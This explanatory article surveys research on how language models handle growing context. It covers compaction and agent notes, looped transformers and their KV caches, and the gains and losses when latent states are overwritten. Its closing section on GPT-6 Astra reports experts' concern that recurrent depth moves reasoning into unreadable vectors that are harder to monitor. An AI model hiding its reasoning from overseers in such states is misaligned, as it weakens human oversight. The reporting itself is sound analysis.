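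Comparisons between methods also depend on how many tokens each one carries. Muennighoff and colleagues found that Prefix Sliding balanced speed and accuracy better than restarting from the latest tokens or from a summary. But they limited both alternatives to 256 tokens, whereas Aghajohari and colleagues' version of Delethink carries 4,000. Their result is therefore weak evidence about resets that carry more tokens.

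### Notes and compaction in working agents

An AI agent works by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a program or opening a file, and reading the result. The actions and results go into its context, which can fill up over hours of work even if the agent writes little reasoning. Compaction usually starts when the context reaches a set size, and the summary covers the task, the progress so far and the remaining work. Muennighoff and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Cursor's coding model Composer among the models that use compaction.

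Notes are files that the agent writes during the task and keeps outside its context. They survive compaction and take up no space in the context until the agent opens them. An agent can store far more in notes than in a summary and can return to details that the summary left out. But it has to recognise that a detail matters, both when it writes the note and when it needs to look for it.

How much notes help depends on the model. Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 play Slay the Spire, a card game in which the player builds a deck over a long series of fights, with and without files that it could write to and read later. According to the company's June 2026 launch page, the files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as they improved Claude Opus 4.8's. The files worked the same way for both models, so Fable 5 must have been better at deciding what to write down or at using what it had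 written. The ratio doesn't show how large either gain was.

A model that keeps only notes can still lose important information. GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 in the test where it could carry forward only its own notes, and gpt-oss soon lost track of its MD5 calculation without its earlier reasoning.

In agent tasks, unlike in most mathematics problems, a single web page or file can also be longer than the whole window and push out everything the agent was working on. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest having the agent read long files in pieces, or blocking outputs above a certain size. They also cite work showing that models struggle to retain important information through repeated summaries. User instructions may be especially easy to lose. A system that treats them as ordinary recent text will eventually delete them, but adding every instruction to the permanent prompt makes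 the context grow again.

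## Does it help to overwrite the internal state instead of adding to the context?

Overwriting helps on some tasks, mainly those where a model must track something that changes step by step. It doesn't stop the context from growing in most looped transformers, because they still write out their reasoning and every written token adds a position. Each new state can also erase a correct result held in the old one. Small puzzle-solving models did much better when they retained part of their earlier states, so accumulated latent states aren't harmful in themselves, and how a model weights them seems to matter more.

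### One token's path through the loop

*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a technical report from the Nanbeige LLM Lab, describes an open model that passes each token through its layers twice. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model design, the token's embedding first goes through all 22 layers. The hidden state from layer 22 then goes back into layer 1 and through the same layers again. The model chooses the next token only after this second pass.

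The token therefore goes through 44 layers of computation, although the model stores weights for only 22. The second pass replaces the token's hidden state without adding a position to the context.

The KV cache, however, keeps the keys and values from both passes. Layer 1 receives a different hidden state on the second pass, so it computes different keys and values. Later tokens read the first-pass entries during their first pass and the second-pass entries during their second. Each position has 44 sets of keys and values instead of 22, so a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens leaves 440,000 sets in the cache instead of 220,000.

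These extra entries take up memory, but they don't dilute attention as extra positions can. The model compares a second-pass query only with second-pass keys, so it spreads attention over the same number of items as an ordinary transformer does. Nanbeige still writes its reasoning as text, though, and each written token adds another item. Its developers trained it on contexts of up to 256,000 tokens.

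Looping also doesn't remove the limit that Wang and colleagues described for ordinary transformers. If a result is computed at the end of the second pass, later tokens can read it only near the end of their own second pass, unless the model writes it down.

### The cost of a cache for every pass

The Nanbeige developers tried sharing one set of keys and values between the two passes. This halved the cache, but the model gained less from looping, so they kept both sets. They also found that more passes helped only slightly and made training slower and less stable.

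A looped model's cache grows in proportion to the number of passes. In *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of 12 layers run four times, which need 48 sets of keys and values for each token. To find out how much of this is redundant, they trained a looped model that could mix keys and values from its current and earlier passes, and penalised it for using more storage. Later passes then relied more on the first pass's entries but still used those from intermediate passes.

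This suggests that a token's entries contain some information that every pass needs and some that is specific to each pass. Zheng and colleagues therefore store one shared vector per token, plus a small supplement for each layer on each pass. In models with about 450 million parameters, this reduced the cache to roughly a twelfth of its usual size, and the models predicted text slightly better than ordinary looped ones.

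*LSTM-Style Looped Transformers with Shared KV Caches* (2026) instead has every pass read the final-pass keys and values of earlier tokens. The default model needs 4 sets of keys and values per token instead of 15. Even on its first pass, a new token can use the finished results of earlier tokens, which it can't do in an ordinary looped transformer. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) adds loops to an existing model without enlarging its cache, by storing keys and values from one additional pass after the loop ends.

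Shared storage can still lose information, because different passes attend to partly different tokens. *LoopKV* (2026) reports that in Ouro 1.4B, an open looped model from ByteDance, the tokens that matter most to the third pass overlap by 83 per cent with those that matter most to the fourth.

### How much the extra depth helps

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters on about 800 billion tokens. Two layers process the prompt, four layers form the loop, and two more turn the result into a prediction. The loop starts from random numbers and receives the processed prompt again on every pass, so the model doesn't have to preserve the question in its state. With 32 passes, a token goes through 132 layers of computation.

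Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training so that users could choose the number later. They tested the model at four loop counts. From the lowest to the highest, accuracy rose from 49.1 to 69.9 per cent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 43.5 to 65.2 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how a short passage continues. The last increase added only about half a point on each test. Raschka notes that mathematics and programming benefited from more loops than HellaSwag did.

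Part of this rise is expected from the design, because a model that starts from random numbers and runs only a few loops has done little processing of the prompt. Its lowest score is therefore a poor stand-in for an ordinary transformer's. Geiping and colleagues also report gains up to a computational load equivalent to 50 billion parameters. That figure measures the computation used to run the model, not the quality of its answers.

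Raschka describes a fairer comparison, *SMELT* (September 2026), which matched looped and ordinary models for computation per token, total parameters and cache size. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8 to 18 per cent less training computation to reach the same loss. Looping also seems to help with reasoning more than with remembering facts. In *Beyond Parameters* (2025), which Raschka also summarises, reusing layers improved multi-step mathematics but hardly changed how much information a model could memorise.

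### Replacing a state while reading

A looped transformer overwrites a state at each position, but it still passes its results from one position to the next as text. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* presents a model that also carries a replaceable state forward through the prompt.

The system divides the prompt into short chunks. After the model processes a chunk, a small extra network reads its hidden states and writes a thought in words, or nothing if the chunk doesn't call for one. Another network compresses this thought into a state of fixed size, which the system adds to the embeddings of the next chunk:

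X̃ᵢ = Xᵢ + Sᵢ

Here Xᵢ holds the embeddings of chunk i, and Sᵢ is the state made from the latest thought. Suppose a coin starts heads up, then Alice flips it, then Bob does. The thought is "tails" after Alice's flip and "heads" after Bob's. Neither word takes up a position in the main model's context.

Some information from the old states remains available to later chunks, even though the number of positions doesn't grow. Each state changes the hidden states of the chunk it is added to, and that chunk's keys and values stay in the cache.

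The researchers, from Google and two Israeli universities, trained Qwen2.5 0.5B on two tasks. Parity works like the coin example, while Variables involves several numbers that change and affect one another. They trained separate models on problems with up to 10, 20 or 40 operations until each was perfect at those lengths. They then tested each model on problems from its training maximum up to 100 operations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

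| Method | Parity: trained up to 10, 20, 40 | Variables: trained up to 10, 20, 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.7, 57.5, 59.6 | 2.2, 2.2, 2.2 |
| Written chain of thought | 12.4, 38.1, 64.4 | 6.8, 35.5, 87.8 |
| Thinking States | 98.4, 99.0, 100.0 | 33.8, 87.2, 97.7 |

Thinking States extended to longer problems much better than written reasoning did, especially after training on short problems. But the growing context may not be the reason. A thinking state is produced where the next operation appears in the prompt, whereas a model that writes its reasoning after the prompt has to find its place in the list of operations at every step. Written reasoning also scored 12.4 per cent on parity, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the model may often have failed to give a valid answer.

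On GSM8K, written reasoning got 60.5 per cent of answers correct, compared with 42.2 for Thinking States, 34.1 for answering directly and 32.7 for Coconut. Thinking States was 2.7 times as fast as written reasoning, so it may be useful where speed matters. On questions that require combining two facts, Thinking States and written reasoning were almost equally accurate.

Word problems usually put the question at the end, which may explain part of the difference. A model that thinks while reading has to choose its calculations before it reaches the question. In the coin problem, every flip needs the same update whatever comes later. The method also needs training examples that show which thought belongs at which point in the prompt. The researchers produced these with fixed rules or a stronger model, and both are easier when the steps follow the order of the text.

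### When extra loops make answers worse

*Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested Ouro with more loops than the four used in its training, with and without a correction that limits how each loop changes the hidden states. The table shows Ouro 1.4B's scores after 4, 8 and 16 loops. CoQA contains conversational questions about a passage, TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can identify what a word in a sentence refers to.

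| Test | Original model: 4, 8, 16 loops | With the correction: 4, 8, 16 loops |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.3, 64.6, 53.1 | 65.7, 65.9, 65.9 |
| CoQA | 81.6, 79.0, 57.7 | 81.3, 81.3, 81.3 |
| TriviaQA | 44.0, 35.8, 16.7 | 43.4, 43.5, 43.4 |
| WinoGrande | 71.8, 69.4, 65.6 | 71.0, 71.4, 72.0 |

Extra loops add no positions to the context, so the original model's losses must come from the repeated computation. Repeated computation may also be part of why Coconut became less accurate with more latent thoughts.

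Fine-tuning with varied loop counts didn't solve the problem on GSM8K. Liu, Guo and colleagues trained versions of Ouro on mathematics with between 2 and 16 loops, then ran them for longer. Accuracy fell by a relative 77.2 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 0.8 per cent with the correction.

They propose two causes. The first loop may change a token's hidden state so much that, if it goes wrong, later loops rarely repair it. Later loops may also keep shifting a state that was already right until the answer becomes wrong. Their correction replaces the usual update with

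hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + ηₜΔₜ

where Δₜ is the change proposed by loop t. One small network chooses ηₜ, a number between 0 and 2, for each token on each loop. Another network adjusts the direction of the change, and the system caps its size. The original model's weights stay fixed.

The evidence for the two causes comes largely from plots of how hidden states move, which don't show that a particular movement made an answer wrong. Removing parts of the correction is more informative. Accuracy on GSM8K was 45.6 per cent after 4 loops and 40.4 after 32 with only the network that controls the size of the change. It fell from 50.7 per cent to 0.5 over the same range with only the network that adjusts the direction. Using both networks gave 72.1 per cent after 4 loops and 73.0 after 32. Controlling the size therefore prevented the collapse, but good accuracy required both networks.

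The correction mostly prevents damage from extra loops but does little to make them useful. The corrected model's scores after 16 loops are within a point of its scores after 4, and its MMLU score after 16 loops is still below the original model's after 4. Stopping at the trained number of loops would do about as well on these tests, although the best number can differ between tasks.

### Training a model to keep its answer

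A model may lose a correct answer because its training never required it to keep one. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse in Looped Transformers*, using small artificial machines. Each machine has a table that gives a new state and an output for every combination of current state and input symbol. The model received the table and 32 input symbols, worked through one symbol per loop, and had to give the final state and output.

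Models trained to give the right answer only at loop 32 were always right at that loop. Their accuracy fell to 60.8 per cent one loop later and to 22.3 per cent by loop 64.

Zhou and colleagues then changed only which answer they checked during training. At the end of the loop, they checked one position chosen at random instead of always checking the last. The model had finished with most of these positions many loops earlier, so it had to preserve their answers until the end. With this training, it kept 99.8 per cent of its final answers at loop 64. Varying the number of loops during training also helped, raising accuracy at loop 64 from 30.0 to 85.6 per cent with nearly equal total computation.

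In this case, replacing the state at every loop did no lasting harm after suitable training. But the experiments used small transformers on one artificial task, and the researchers knew every intermediate answer. Such answers are harder to supply for a long proof or an open-ended programming task.

### Erasing results that were already right

In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked correct results across the loops of TRM, a model with 7 million parameters that solves grid puzzles. TRM overwrites its state at every loop. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, its accuracy peaked at 62.2 per cent after 468 layers of computation and fell to 58.1 per cent after 1,872.

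The researchers tracked TRM's solution as it looped. TRM later put a wrong digit, at least once, in 20.9 per cent of the cells that were correct halfway through the run. In one comparison set, it had also lost 19.7 per cent of its correct solutions 36 updates after first reaching them.

Their own model, InfiLoop, carries forward a weighted average of all the states it has produced. If zᵢ is the state produced by loop i, the next loop receives

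hₜ = Σᵢ αₜᵢzᵢ, where αₜᵢ is proportional to exp(sᵢ − λ(t − i))

The model learns to give each state a score, sᵢ, and λ sets how quickly older states lose weight. InfiLoop doesn't have to store the whole list, because it can compute the same average step by step:

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + γₜ(zₜ − hₜ₋₁)

The step size γₜ is large when the newest state scores well compared with what the model has already retained. γₜ averaged about 0.40 while InfiLoop searched for a solution and rose to 0.91 when it found one.

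This protects a solution because states with a completely correct board score higher, with a median of 7.25 compared with 2.75 for states with 20 wrong cells. In the trained model, older states lose 56 per cent of their weight per step. With these median scores, a state with 20 wrong cells that follows a correct one would move the average only about 2.5 per cent of the way towards itself. The protection weakens if several bad states follow in a row, and the fifth would move the average about 31 per cent of the way. The model therefore has to keep producing good states to keep a solution.

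Overwriting the internal state usually helped. InfiLoop reached 90.9 per cent accuracy after 1,872 layers of computation, and every solution it found in the comparison set was still there 36 updates later. It changed only 2.4 per cent of its correct cells to a wrong digit. When the researchers slightly disturbed its state, it kept all its solved puzzles.

So a model that combined its earlier latent states did better than one that discarded them, which is direct evidence against the view that accumulated latent states are harmful in themselves. But simply accumulating them would not have worked. Li, Muhtar and colleagues also trained versions of InfiLoop that weighted older states differently. The table shows the percentage of Sudoku puzzles each version solved with the number of loops used in training and with many more.

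| Weight of older states | Loops as in training | Many more loops |
|---|---|---|
| More than newer ones | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| No difference by age | 38.4 | 40.2 |
| Less than newer ones, at a fixed rate | 74.0 | 77.9 |
| Less than newer ones, at a learned rate | 82.1 | 89.7 |

Without a preference for newer states, InfiLoop did much worse than TRM, which keeps only the newest state. InfiLoop also blends its history into one fixed-size vector per position, while Coconut keeps every latent thought as a separate entry that attention can select or ignore. InfiLoop's results therefore show that old latent states can be useful, but not that a growing list of them would work as well.

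Replacing the state doesn't always make accuracy fall, either. Li, Muhtar and colleagues trained another copy of TRM with its developers' published recipe. It scored 73.6 per cent in the standard test and 83.65 per cent on a sample of puzzles when it ran for 24,960 layers. InfiLoop still did better on that sample, with 92.74 per cent.

### Stored states can also get in the way

In *LSTM-UT*, Kavuncu and Hafez (2026) found a task where keeping every earlier state hurt performance. The task was to compute Rule 30, a procedure that turns one row of zeros and ones into the next, with each new cell depending on three cells in the row before. The rows soon look random, and an error in one cell spreads to others in later rows. They gave small looped transformers a row of 64 cells and had them compute one new row per loop. They trained the models on up to 12 steps and tested them on 60 or more.

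An ordinary looped transformer, which carries only its latest state, got no complete row right at step 60. CoTFormer, which stores the keys and values of every earlier loop and lets later loops read them all, did worse. Only one of its five training runs learned the task, and that run stayed accurate for at most three steps beyond its training. When CoTFormer's memory was limited to the most recent loop, every run learned the task and stayed accurate for four to eight extra steps.

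Attention may explain part of the difference. Entries from different passes compete for attention in CoTFormer but not in Nanbeige. By CoTFormer's twelfth loop, a query can attend to 768 entries for 64 cells, and only the latest 64 describe the current row. The others have the same form but outdated contents, much like the competing statements in Liu's lookup test. Correcting the current state after a mistake also rescued the calculation more reliably when the researchers cleared the stored entries.

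The ordinary looped transformer needed only a small change. Kavuncu and Hafez multiplied the old state by 0.9 before adding each update:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + Δ(xₜ)

With this change, the model got 99.6 per cent of rows completely right at step 60. Small errors halved within about 6 loops, compared with 39 before.

However, the decay didn't help models recall earlier rows. In a recall test, the ordinary looped transformer recalled 53.8 per cent of rows, and the version with a decay of 0.9 recalled 53.7 per cent. A version that learned how much of each update to accept recalled 70.5 per cent. LSTM-UT, the researchers' own design, adds a separate fixed-size memory with learned rules for writing, forgetting and reading. It was the only model in the leading group on both tasks, getting 99.7 per cent of rows right at step 60 in one and recalling 67.6 per cent in the other.

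The Sudoku and Rule 30 results are compatible. A correct Sudoku digit stays correct, so an earlier state can still help many loops later. In Rule 30, once a new row is computed, the previous one is no longer useful for computing later rows. Long reasoning produces both kinds of information, so a model should keep a proven lemma but discard an old running total.

The timing of the save also matters. Zhou and colleagues froze each position's hidden state at the loop where its answer first became readable. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent to between 4 and 6 per cent, even in models that normally kept their answers. Freezing the states four loops later did not lower accuracy. An answer can therefore be readable in a state before later steps can use it, so a system that saves the state as soon as the answer is readable would save it too early.

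### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the technology news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, wrote that the technique applies to part of the model's architecture. According to Kahn, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of the technique, and Pachocki promised more details later. Recurrent depth moves some of the model's reasoning into vectors that people can't read, which makes that reasoning harder to monitor.

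Pachocki said Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, but that doesn't show whether the model loops. Raschka considered looping highly likely but pointed out that a deeper stack of ordinary layers would also fit that limit. OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised details, so the number of loops and the layers they cover remain unknown.

The limit rules out dozens of passes through a stack as deep as GPT-4's. It would allow two passes, as in Nanbeige, or more passes through a smaller group of layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* adds that this kind of looping doesn't build up a separate hidden state over a whole response. Astra still has to carry results from one token to later ones through its text and KV cache.

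Astra scored much better on ARC-AGI-3 when the system preserved its earlier reasoning, which suggests that it still depends heavily on that record. Raschka attributes Astra's overall performance mainly to better training methods and data, and thinks looping contributed little. Astra's success on long tasks is therefore not evidence that overwriting can replace a growing context.
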